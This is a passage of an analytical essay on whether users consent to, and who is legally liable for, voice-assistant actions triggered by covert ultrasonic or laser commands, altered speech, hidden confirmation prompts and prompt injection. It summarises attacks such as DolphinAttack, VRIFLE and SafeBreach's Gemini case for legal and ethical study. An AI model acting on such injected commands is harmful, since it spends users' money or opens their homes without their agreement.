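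The theories differ if the owner is awake and happy for the door to open because a friend is due to arrive. The owner may then have consented on the Mental View, but not on the Behavioral View. Even on the Mental View, the attacker is still to blame, having known nothing of the owner's wishes. Dougherty makes the two views less different by separating whether an act is wrong from how wrong it is. Opening the door without any expression of consent could be wrong even if the owner is happy for it to open, but much worse if it is also against the owner's will.

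The two accounts also differ over slips of the tongue. On the Mental View, an owner who says "front door" but means the back door has not consented to opening the front door. On Bolinger's account, their words would probably be enough for consent. That seems a fair way to treat a user's own mistake, but it is no reason to treat an attacker's words as the user's.

A company could mount a stronger defense using a model that Bolinger attributes to Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer. On this model, someone may act permissibly without another person's consent if they treat that person fairly and respond reasonably to what they reasonably believe is an expression of consent. Software has no beliefs in the relevant sense, so the test would be whether the company acted reasonably in designing an assistant that accepts such commands. Nine years after the first DolphinAttack results, it is hard to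 argue that letting these commands unlock a front door is reasonable. Even if the defense succeeded, it would show only that the company acted permissibly, not that the owner consented.

Designers do not have to settle the dispute over whether consent is a state of mind, because an assistant cannot observe anyone's state of mind and has to rely on evidence. Dougherty's *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (2018) takes a similar approach to sexual consent. It defends requiring people to express consent because this provides evidence, and it takes no position on whether consent itself is mental.

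### From received words to consent

When an assistant carries out a command, the case for saying that the user consented usually runs as follows:

1. The assistant received words requesting an action.
2. The words came from the user.
3. The user meant them as a request to the assistant.
4. The user understood what the assistant would do.
5. The request covers this action.

Therefore, the user consented to the action.

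If an adult in their own hall says "Alexa, open the front door", all five premises are almost certainly true, but the assistant directly establishes only the first. A voice match gives some evidence of who spoke, and a wake word gives some evidence that they were addressing the device, but neither shows what the speaker understood.

The argument also assumes that the user is competent and acting freely. If a burglar forces an owner to give the command, all five premises are true, but the owner has not validly consented. If a premise is false, the argument fails, but the user may still have consented in another way, such as in advance.

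#### Words from someone else

The assistant receives the words of an ultrasonic command, but they do not come from the user. The user has made no request, so there is nothing the user could have meant or understood.

In the Burger King advertisement, the person who deliberately addressed the device was an actor speaking for the advertiser. Viewers had agreed at most to watch television and had not asked to hear about a burger.

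#### The user's words to someone else

Overheard talk does come from the user. If the assistant's microphone is still open when a user suggests to a friend that they order a pizza, a voice match would correctly identify the user, who may even want the pizza. But the user was making a suggestion to the friend, who might have said no, and had not chosen a restaurant or seen a price. Even supporters of the Mental View think consent requires something more definite than a passing wish, such as a decision not to object to the act.

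#### Words that change on the way

An attack such as VRIFLE can turn a user's question about the weather into a command to open the door. The user has addressed the assistant deliberately and in their own voice, so the evidence about the speaker is genuine, even though the user did not make the request that the assistant acts on.

In the party example, Jane gave an invitation and Ken held it back. Here, the attacker delivers a request that the user never made. So even if Jim had Jane's consent, that is no reason to think the user agreed to open the door.

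If the attacker removes the word "don't" from a command, the user has actively refused the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's "no" often counts even when the patient lacks the competence or information for a valid "yes". Refusal therefore requires less competence and information than consent, which makes it especially serious for an assistant to act on a refusal as if it were agreement.

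#### A "yes" to an unheard question

In SafeBreach's tests of Gemini, the user heard a harmless question and said "yes", and the software applied that answer to a silent question about opening a window. The user meant the "yes" for the assistant but was agreeing only to what they had heard, so they had not consented to opening the window.

Dougherty's later book, *The Scope of Consent*, offers a more exact test of what consent covers. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets it out in a review of the book. An act falls within someone's consent only if

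- the person has given consent and has not withdrawn it
- the available evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that they intended it to apply to this act
- the evidence that a properly careful check would produce also supports that interpretation.

A careful check in the Gemini case would have shown that the assistant never spoke its question about the window in a form the user could understand. The user therefore did not consent to opening the window.

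Ichikawa objects that this test confuses whether someone has consented with whether others have checked. In Ichikawa's example, you ask to use a neighbour's garden and the neighbour says yes, but a passing train drowns out the answer. Ichikawa thinks the neighbour has consented but you should still ask again. On Dougherty's test, the consent does not yet cover your plans, because you lack sufficient evidence.

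Suppose a user tells an assistant to open the windows, "but only in the kitchen", and a lorry drowns out the last words. Under both accounts, if the assistant can detect that it missed something, it should ask again before opening the bedroom window. Both accounts also imply that the user in the Gemini case did not consent, because there was no agreement to open the window that noise could have hidden.

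#### A purchase under a broad instruction

A user might tell an assistant, "Order coffee filters, and don't spend more than $20." Dougherty counts an instruction as a way of consenting because it expresses what the person wants done. So the user has consented to the assistant buying a $12 packet of filters and charging their usual card, even though they never approved the exact brand.

A subscription at $12 a month is different because the user asked for an order, not a continuing commitment, and although each payment is below $20, a year's supply costs $144. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* distinguishes general authority to buy something from agreement to the terms of the purchase. An assistant may have that authority and still accept terms the user did not agree to.

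The table shows how the five premises apply to the six cases.

| Case | Assistant received the words | Words came from the user | User meant them for the assistant | User understood the action | Request covers the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic command to open a door | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Television advertisement | Yes | No | No, though the advertiser did | No | No |
| Overheard talk about pizza | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
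| Weather question altered into a command to open a door | Yes | Only the original words | Only the original words | No | No |
| "Yes" to an unheard question about a window | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an answer to another question | No | No |
| Purchase under a broad instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | In general terms | Depends on the item and terms |

Better voice recognition could help with the ultrasonic command and the advertisement, but not with the other four cases, where the user is the one speaking. In those cases, the assistant needs evidence of what the user meant and understood.

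### Does setting up a voice-controlled lock count as consent?

An owner who connects a lock to an assistant knows that spoken words can open it. With Alexa, the owner also had to turn on voice unlocking and choose a PIN. A company could argue that the owner therefore gave standing permission for the door to open whenever the assistant receives a valid command, including a covert one.

The company would be right that people can consent in advance, but it matters what the owner agreed to. Companies present voice control as a way for customers to operate their own doors, so owners presumably agree to it as a way for themselves and people they trust to get in. The lock, however, opens whenever the microphone's output contains the right words. Its behaviour may match what the owner agreed to for years, until somebody attacks it.

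Some owners may realize that the lock responds to the words no matter who sends them, but knowing that something might happen is different from agreeing to it. People who fit an ordinary lock know that a burglar might pick it, but accepting that risk does not give the burglar permission to enter. An owner who has never heard that light can operate a microphone has not knowingly accepted even the risk of a laser attack.

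Accepting a risk can still affect whom the owner may fairly blame. Consent permits a particular party to do something, so an owner could allow a company to act on any command that passes its checks without allowing an attacker to send one. If the company explained the danger clearly, the owner might have less reason to blame it, but would have just as much reason to blame the attacker.

A company might instead appeal to presumed consent, as doctors sometimes do when treating unconscious patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term can mean either that the person presumably did agree or that they presumably would have agreed if someone could have asked them. Neither is plausible for a burglary. An owner might well have agreed to a lamp coming on at dusk. That makes an unrequested lamp a minor matter, but it doesn't mean the owner did agree.

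#### When advance permission is enough

An owner can consent to an action that happens while they are asleep. Suppose they set the assistant to lock the front door at 11 p.m. every night. They chose the action, the door and the time, and they can cancel the schedule whenever they like, so the assistant doesn't need their approval each night. If an attacker makes the assistant unlock the door at 3 a.m., the owner is just as unaware, but they never agreed to let the attacker start that action.

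Standing permission is therefore enough when the owner understood the kind of action they were allowing, who or what could start it, and its limits, and the action stays within those terms. An owner who lets a cleaner unlock the door on Friday mornings has consented when the cleaner does so. A rule that anyone may switch on the hall light also counts as consent, because the owner deliberately included strangers.

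More freedom for the assistant calls for more precise limits. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes four levels of delegation to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user:

- The agent prepares a purchase or a draft, and the user approves it.
- The agent handles routine tasks alone, such as renewing a subscription, within limits like a maximum price.
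- The agent buys or signs on the user's behalf, with a permission that others can verify, for example to spend up to €100.
- The agent completes a chain of actions across several services, such as comparing, booking and paying, within budgets and lists of approved services.

Separate permissions can also combine into something the user did not agree to. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent allowed to read customer records and write to a marketing platform. If it moves the records to the platform, it uses them in a way that no customer explicitly approved. The same could happen at home with an assistant allowed to read the calendar and send emails, a combination the AudioHijack attack exploited.

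An agent's digital credentials may also keep working for hours after someone revokes the permission behind them, according to ITPro. An owner who tells an assistant to stop buying things withdraws consent at that moment, so a purchase an hour later would lack consent even if the software still treated the purchase as valid.

### Asking for consent by voice

An assistant can ask the user for consent just before acting instead of relying on old or vague permissions. Research on how well this works has focused mainly on sharing personal data rather than unlocking doors or making purchases, but in each case the user has to hear, understand and freely answer a spoken question.

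Amazon introduced "voice-forward consent" for Alexa in 2021, so that users could give an add-on access to their data without opening the phone app. In Amazon's sample conversation, a user asks a taxi add-on for a ride. The add-on explains that it needs the user's name, location and phone number, and Alexa asks for permission. The user can answer "I approve" or "no".

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) argue in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* that this process undermines informed consent. By default, Alexa waits eight seconds for an answer before asking again, which puts pressure on the user. Someone who refuses will probably lose the ride after spending time arranging it, so they may agree just to avoid starting again with another add-on.

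A spoken consent request can also convey only a little information. The sample request takes about 20 seconds, enough for 60 words at a moderate 180 words a minute. It does not identify the developer or make clear whether the add-on wants one person's data or data from the whole account. Users could not withdraw their consent by voice. Alexa also used the same voice for its own questions as for the add-on's, so a malicious add-on could imitate the whole consent request without the user hearing any difference.

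#### What the experts recommended

Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, then asked eight experts from universities, industry and the public sector to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. The experts judged how relevant each requirement was, whether companies could act on it and how usable it would be. Seven scored highly on all three:

- The user must make a clear affirmative statement.
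- The request must sound clearly distinct from the add-on, for example by using a different voice.
- The assistant must explain how to withdraw consent.
- Users must be able to withdraw it by voice.
- The assistant must say whether the add-on will track them.
- Every add-on that uses spoken consent must publish a privacy policy.
- The company running the assistant must regularly check that links to these policies work.

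The experts also liked letting users set general rules in advance, since people who face constant requests tend to approve them without thinking. But one warned that "you can't just collect blanket consent", because add-ons use data for different purposes. Seymour and colleagues explain that a rule such as "transport services may use my location" could apply to any number of companies and purposes the user knows nothing about. Such a rule does not meet the requirement in European data protection law that consent be specific and informed. An instruction to lock one door every night is specific enough to avoid this problem.

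Online tools already let people refuse tracking in general, and Seymour and colleagues point out that these tools do not have to meet the requirements for consent. A blanket refusal is easier to justify than a blanket agreement, just as a patient's refusal of treatment can be valid without the understanding that consent requires.

These recommendations come from a small panel that included no practising lawyers, but they are still useful for questioning the idea that any recorded "yes" is enough to establish consent.

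#### Later tests with users

*Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation in Voice Permission* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on how people respond to spoken requests. In the first, 343 participants read or heard a request from an imaginary app. They were less willing to accept a moderately intrusive request, such as one that would let the app share data with other European companies, when it was spoken than when it was written. There was no significant difference for mild or highly intrusive requests.

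Some participants did not take in the information in a request, whether they heard it or read it. The mildest request stated that the app would delete the data after the interaction, but one person who heard it and another who read it still wanted to know how long the app would keep their data.

The second experiment tested whether a voice could influence the answer. The 594 participants heard "Please choose Decline or Accept", sometimes with one option spoken 20% faster. For the moderately intrusive request, 39.7% accepted when both words were spoken at normal speed, 44.3% when "Decline" was faster and 55.8% when "Accept" was faster.

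This is weak evidence of manipulation. The researchers had expected a faster "Accept" to reduce acceptance, and the differences were not statistically significant at any single level of intrusiveness. They found a significant effect only when they combined the two altered versions, which they decided to do after seeing that both seemed to increase acceptance. But participants who heard an altered version did not rate the speed of the words as more important to their decision, so if the effect is real, people may not notice it.

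In *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Alexa users and then played recordings of different privacy notices to 160 people. Participants generally preferred to hear a notice in Alexa's usual voice before an add-on asked for information, whereas the experts in the 2023 study had wanted a clearly distinct voice. A familiar voice may be more pleasant, but it does not help users tell who is asking, so the experts' advice seems better where a mistake would do serious harm.

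One interviewee worried that an assistant might interpret "no" as "yes". Requiring a distinctive phrase such as "I approve" should reduce such accidental errors, but it would not stop an attacker who can alter the transcript.

### People who never agreed

The wrong person may answer even a clear and well-timed question. Another of Sabir and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that anyone can talk to an Alexa device and give it information. A visitor could say "I approve" and release the account holder's phone number. Seymour and colleagues raise the same concern in their 2023 paper and cite earlier work that found assistants had high error rates in recognizing individual voices.

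One person in a home usually sets up the assistant, accepts the terms and connects the lock. A partner, child or lodger who sleeps behind the same door may never have agreed to any of this. The owner's consent to the door opening by voice does not count as the lodger's consent, unless the lodger has let the owner make such decisions for them.

Visitors' silence is weak evidence of agreement. A patient who holds out an arm for an injection agrees through a convention that both sides understand, but no such convention makes sitting near a smart speaker a way of agreeing to whatever it does. Many guests will not notice the speaker. A guest who notices it and stays may have accepted that it could record them, but this does not mean they agreed to let it unlock the door while they sleep.

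*More than just informed*, a survey of 360 people about data collection in smart homes, examined whether consent was freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic, specific and easy to give. All six affected how acceptable people found the data collection, and making consent less freely given had the greatest effect. Giving consent freely is a particular problem for people who live with someone else's assistant because, unlike a dinner guest, a child cannot leave and a lodger may have nowhere else to go.

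Respondents considered device owners the most responsible for obtaining consent. It is reasonable to expect owners to tell guests that a speaker is listening, or to ask a lodger before connecting the front door lock. But most owners cannot explain how ultrasound or a laser might operate that lock, so they can warn the rest of the household only if the manufacturer has explained the risk to them.

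## Legal responsibility for actions the user did not request

Suppose an owner has linked a voice assistant to a debit card. While the owner is asleep, a stranger uses an inaudible command to order a $300 gift card from an online shop, which emails it to an address the stranger controls. The owner sees the payment in the morning and disputes it.

The owner did not consent to this purchase on any plausible account of consent, but that does not settle the legal dispute. The law asks three separate questions:

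- Attribution: does the order count as the owner's act?
- Loss: who ends up paying the $300?
- Crime: did the stranger break the law?

A stranger who uses a covert command to make a purchase may be guilty of a crime, and the device's owner may still lose the money. No court appears to have ruled on a purchase or other action caused by a covert command, and the Apple and Google settlements concerned accidental recordings. Lawyers would therefore have to apply rules that legislators wrote for other problems.

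### Whether the order is the owner's act

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that gives electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. Under *Section 9* of the version that the Massachusetts Legislature enacted, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which can be shown "in any manner".

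A person's acts can include what software does for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) calls such software an electronic agent, and its official comments treat it as a tool of the person using it. In one of their examples, a company programs a computer to order goods when inventory data meets certain conditions, and those orders count as the company's own. Two electronic agents can form a contract without any individual knowing about it, because the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines.

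The owner of a voice assistant cannot avoid responsibility for a purchase just by proving that they were asleep when it was made. If they had told the assistant to reorder coffee every month, they would be responsible for a coffee order placed at 3 a.m.

The gift card is different because a stranger gave the instruction. According to the comments, the rule attributes a record to "the person operating or programing the machine", not to the machine itself. The stranger was arguably the person operating the assistant that night. The comments also allow evidence of forgery to rebut attribution, and they anticipate disputes in which someone claims that a hacker intervened.

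It may also matter whose electronic agent the assistant is. When Alexa takes an order for Amazon's own shop, Amazon could be the one using the software to make a sale. Under a separate UETA rule, an individual who deals with someone else's electronic agent can form a contract by doing something they are free to refuse to do, and that they know or have reason to know will complete the transaction. A sleeping owner does not meet these conditions.

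The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings between people. If a stranger used a covert voice command to unlock someone's front door, there would be no transaction, and the owner's legal position would depend on other rules, such as negligence law or the terms of an insurance policy.

#### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that explains each article.

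Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. The guide lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. In the gift card case, the owner deployed the assistant, but the stranger controlled the action and benefited from it. The words "for that purpose" also point to the stranger, since the owner was not using the assistant to buy a gift card.

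That reading is plausible but goes beyond the article's main purpose. The guide explains that article 7 links a system's output to a person instead of to the system itself, and that it is not meant to verify who sent a message or decide who is liable. In some circumstances, however, an older UNCITRAL text, the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, lets the recipient treat a message as the apparent sender's even after someone proves that an unauthorized person sent it.

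Article 8 is optional for countries that enact the model law. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it
- the other party knew, or should have known, that they did not expect it.

The guide confirms that article 8 covers interference by third parties as well as faults in the system. The owner would easily meet the first condition, but a single $300 gift card probably looks like an ordinary order to the shop. If the stranger had ordered 40 gift cards in ten minutes, the shop should have suspected something, and the owner could use article 8 to disown the orders. Article 8 therefore helps the owner least when the attacker places a modest order.

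### Slips and altered orders

An owner might also dispute an order that they did place. Suppose they mean to order one gift card but say "four". Under UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also

- promptly report the error and say that they did not intend to be bound
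- take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other party asks
- not have used it or gained any benefit from it.

A seller cannot remove this right in its terms of service, but it can avoid the rule by adding a confirmation step, which the drafters wanted to encourage. In SafeBreach's Gemini attack, though, the assistant asked for confirmation in a form that the user could not hear or understand. A seller would have difficulty arguing that such a request gave the user an opportunity to correct anything.

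The rule covers only the individual's own errors. If an attack such as VRIFLE changes the owner's "one" to "four" on the way to the recognizer, this would probably count as a change rather than an error under UETA's comments. They give the example of a buyer who orders 100 items but whose computer system alters the number to 1,000. If the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have detected the change, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the altered order. Otherwise, the general law of mistake and the parties' contract apply. In the original gift card case, the owner sent nothing, so there is no error or change to correct.

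Under European Union consumer law, a seller taking an online order must make sure that the buyer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If the seller fails to do so, the buyer is not bound by the order. UK law contains the same rule. An owner who was asleep when a stranger placed an order through the assistant has acknowledged nothing, but a court would still have to decide whether an acknowledgment spoken by the stranger could count.

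### Does enabling an assistant authorize what it does?

As with the voice-controlled lock, a shop or bank could argue that the owner authorized the gift card purchase in advance by setting up the assistant. The shop received a normal order from a linked account and could not see who was in the room. If owners could cancel any order by blaming someone else's signal, shops could not safely accept voice orders.

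UNCITRAL's guide starts from a similar principle, that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it does. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* applies the idea to banking. In the firm's view, the law between users and their banks is largely settled: someone who gives payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what that party does with them, unless the bank has been told that the permission has ended or the bank has broken its own security procedures.

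The objection is that the owner authorized the assistant to follow the owner's instructions, and a hijacked assistant follows someone else's. Goodwin's examples concern agents that receive a genuine instruction but fill in the gaps badly. One books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make a connection. That user disputes how the agent carried out a task, whereas the owner in the gift card case never gave the assistant one.

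Two comparisons suggest different answers about whether an owner is bound by an order they did not request. If a burglar uses the owner's signature stamp on an order form, the order is a forgery and the owner is not normally bound. But suppose a caller imitates the owner's voice and persuades the owner's secretary to place the order. Because the secretary often buys things from this shop on the owner's behalf, the owner may be bound through apparent authority, which exists when someone's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that an agent is acting for them.

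An assistant exercises no judgment when it receives a valid command for a fixed action, so it is more like the stamp, which fits UETA's description of software as a tool. An assistant built on a language model is a little more like the secretary, because it interprets requests and chooses how to carry them out. The resemblance is strongest in prompt injection, where the user did give the assistant a task.

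The stamp is the better comparison for a command that a stranger injects directly. The shop relied on the order innocently, which is a reason to consider sharing the loss, but that does not make the order the owner's.

### Who bears the loss

The $300 has already left the owner's account, so the practical dispute is likely to be with the bank, under payment law.

#### Debit cards in the United States

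The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorized transfers from their accounts. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit. The gift card purchase seems to qualify. The claim would be much weaker if the stranger had ordered headphones that arrived at the owner's home and the owner had kept them.

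The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer has given an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, defines this term broadly, as a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion applies even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If someone lends a relative a debit card to spend $50 and the relative spends $300, the bank does not have to refund the extra $250.

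The owner gave card details to the company that runs the assistant, so the result may depend on who initiated the payment. If the stranger initiated it, the exception does not apply, because the owner never gave the stranger anything. If the company initiated it, acting on a command its software processed as a request, the bank can argue that the company is like the relative who overspent. The first reading seems more natural, since only the stranger wanted the payment. But Goodwin's broad view of handed-over credentials shows how a bank might defend the second.

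Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for an unauthorized transfer. The bank cannot hold the consumer liable at all unless it has already explained the consumer's liability, whom to notify and which days count as business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

#### Credit cards and business accounts

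Different rules apply if the owner had linked a credit card. Goodwin explains that a card payment is authorized if the person who initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The stranger had none of these, although a bank might argue that the assistant had apparent authority. A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds.

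Business accounts have the least protection. If a business and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payment orders, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally bound even by an order it did not authorize. A shopkeeper who connected an assistant to a business account could therefore lose money that a consumer would recover.

#### The United Kingdom

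Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider, usually by entering a PIN or passing a biometric check. The provider must refund an unauthorized payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence. It generally must also refund the customer if it did not apply strong customer authentication, a stricter identity check, when the law required it.

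The UK test is simpler to apply to the gift card than the American one, because the payer gave no consent in any form. The bank might argue that the owner was grossly negligent to let an assistant spend money without a PIN. That would be hard to prove against someone who had used the product as its maker intended and had never heard of inaudible commands.

If a customer gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN, that person's payments may count as authorized. Coyle supports this point with a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. However, the service often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

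The UK rules work less well when the attacker deceives the assistant after the owner has approved payments in general. Britain's reimbursement scheme for authorized push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money, assumes that a human was deceived. Coyle points out that if the criminal deceives an AI agent instead, the payment may remain legally authorized even though the consumer made no real decision about it. The loss could then be left uncovered by payment law, consumer protection and product liability.

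#### The assistant's maker

If the bank refunds the owner, the bank bears the loss at first but may then recover the money from the shop. The company whose assistant accepted the command may pay nothing. UNCITRAL's model law neither creates claims for users against the provider of an automated system nor affects any they may already have. Goodwin regards disputes between users and the companies that make payments for them as the unresolved part of the law in the United States. These disputes depend on the facts of each case and on general principles of contract and agency.

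The EU and UK have very similar payment rules because the UK's implemented an EU directive, but their product liability rules now differ. A revised EU directive makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. In some circumstances, courts can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Member states have until December 2026 to implement the directive. In the UK, strict liability still applies mainly to physical goods.

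The EU directive would not help with the gift card, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It could matter more if a covert command injured someone or damaged property, for example by switching on a heater that started a fire. The owner's lawyer might then argue that an assistant is defective if it accepts commands by laser.

### Who must prove what

The bank might say that the owner ordered the gift card and is now lying about it. This is plausible. Goodwin warns merchants about buyers who file formal disputes because they regret a purchase, and such a buyer could easily blame an invisible laser. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses.

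UETA does not expressly assign the burden of proving attribution. Under a Maryland statute on software and other computer information, the party who relies on attribution has to establish it, according to PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*.

| Rules | What needs proof | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | The order was the owner's act | Not specified, but normally the shop if it sues for payment |
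| Maryland statute | The electronic act was the other person's | The party relying on attribution |
| UNCITRAL, article 8 | The order was unexpected, and the shop knew or should have known | Left to national law |
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act | The consumer authorized the transfer | The bank |
| UK Payment Services Regulations | The provider properly authenticated the payment, or the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent | The payment provider |
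| Criminal law | The stranger committed the offence, with the required intent | The prosecution |

The bank's best evidence might be an entry in the assistant's log with the words of the order and the time. How much such an entry proves depends on how likely it would be under each version of events:

odds after seeing the entry = odds before × (chance of the entry if the owner spoke / chance of the entry if an attacker did it)

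When a user denies giving a voice command, both sides agree that the assistant accepted it. The log would contain the same words whether the command came from the user or from a covert signal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the entry does not change the odds that the user gave the command.

A recorded voice match is some evidence that the owner spoke. Suppose the owner passes the check 95% of the time. If unrelated synthetic voices pass 39% of the time, as they did in the 2017 iPhone test, a match multiplies the odds that the owner spoke by about 2.4. If the attacker used a recording of the owner or a good clone, a match barely changes the odds. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) take a similar approach. Under them, a security procedure creates no presumption, and the weight of the evidence depends on how strong the procedure is.

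Other evidence is more useful. A gift card sent to an address the owner has never used suggests that a stranger placed the order, while a delivery to the owner's home suggests that the owner did. If the company kept the audio, an expert might find the low-frequency distortion that ultrasound leaves. But the owner and the bank may struggle to get that recording from the company. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that the parties may be unable to get information about how a system worked when a third party runs it.

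Under UK regulations and EU law, a provider's record that someone used a payment method is not necessarily enough by itself to prove that the payer authorized the payment. Goodwin similarly advises companies that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough and that the record should establish what the consumer reviewed and approved. Signed authorization records are one way to do this.

### Whether the stranger broke the law

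Ordinary fraud law probably applies if an attacker uses a covert voice command to steal $300. Computer-misuse law is more relevant if the attacker takes nothing, for example if they open a garage door and walk away.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits covert commands well. Someone commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorized. The attacker does not have to guess a password or touch the device. Sending an ultrasonic command to a stranger's phone so that it reads out private messages appears to meet every part of this offence.

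The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines several offences with different requirements. One covers people who access a computer without authorization and obtain information, and another covers people who access one without authorization to commit fraud and obtain something of value. A stranger who uses a covert command to obtain a gift card seems to fall under the second. An attacker who only switches on a lamp obtains neither information nor anything of value, so a prosecutor would have to charge a different offence.

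A defendant might argue that if an assistant obeys anyone within range, everyone is authorized to use it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorization to gates that are either up or down, and a device without a voice check or PIN seems to have no gate. This defence seems weak for a speaker inside a private home, since an unlocked door does not invite strangers in. But it could matter in less hostile cases, such as Burger King's advertisement, which made speakers read out a public web page. The company could argue that the speakers were designed to answer such questions from anybody.

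The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access to such systems without right when the attacker gains it by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Countries can go further, but under this minimum rule, a household whose assistant requires a PIN or voice match has a clearer case than one whose assistant does not.

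A conviction might lead to a compensation order, but only if the police find the attacker. Otherwise, the owner, the bank and the shop have to settle among themselves who bears the loss.

### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would regulate AI agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It is not law, and there is no sign of further action on it.

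The bill would give people the right to appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms. A discussion draft from June, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines these platforms as having more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Companies offering agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In the draft, an agent must

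- act consistently with the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- not pass its authority to another agent without the user's express and specific permission.

Companies could not remove these duties through terms of service or any form of user consent. This restriction would weaken the argument that by switching on an assistant, owners accept whatever it does. The records would also help owners discover purchases they did not request.

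A hijacked assistant that bought a gift card would have acted against its user's directions. But the draft requires the company to maintain "reasonable measures" to ensure that its agents comply, and the FTC could hold it responsible for violations that form a pattern or practice. One successful laser attack would probably not be enough, but an attack that worked in thousands of homes might be. The FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

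The bill does not settle the dispute over the $300. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the introduced version does not address when an agent legally binds its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide losses when an authenticated agent acts without authorization. The firm mentions prompt injection as one likely source of such disputes. The June draft would have several agencies develop proposals on agents that act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake", but only to prevent harm to businesses and the government, not to individual owners.

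## Confirmations, limits and reversal

A person has control over an assistant's action if they can prevent, stop, limit or undo it, and has consented to it if they agreed to it. A user can have one without the other. Alexa, for example, lets users record a message for a radio or podcast host, preview it and cancel it before sending. Once they send it, they cannot delete it, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, so they have lost control of something they agreed to. Amazon also refunds accidental digital purchases if the user asks within seven days, which gives the user some control over a purchase they never agreed to.

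Makers of voice assistants can add safeguards that prevent, limit or reverse an action, and some of these work even after the software has accepted a false command.

### Why a spoken "yes" adds little

Suppose an assistant responds to a covert "open the front door" by asking "Are you sure?" The attacker can send "yes" by the same laser or ultrasonic speaker. If each signal has a 90% chance of working, independently of the other, the question reduces the attack's chance of success only from 90% to

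0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

The reduction may be even smaller, because "yes" is shorter than most commands and assistants usually accept an answer to their own question without a wake word.

A spoken confirmation is still useful against mistakes. If an assistant mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", a user who is listening can correct it. In its rules for device makers, Google similarly says a yes-or-no question can confirm that the user wants to dim a light or set the heating to 28 degrees, but does not recommend one for security devices. Unlocking a door requires a PIN, which an attacker has to know or guess.

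Approval by touch or on a second device removes the weakness because the attacker controls only what the microphone picks up. A laser aimed at a speaker, for example, cannot press a button on the owner's phone. A button press shows that somebody is holding the phone, and a fingerprint, face scan or passcode also gives some evidence of who it is. A screen can also display the exact action, so the user has a chance to notice if an attack has changed "one gift card" to "four".

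### What Alexa, Gemini and Siri require

All three companies treat unlocking a door more strictly than locking it. Alexa asks for a PIN before unlocking, and Google's rules allow a yes-or-no question for locking. The Gemini phone app does not unlock doors. Google says it instead opens the Google Home app, or links to it, so the user can operate the lock there.

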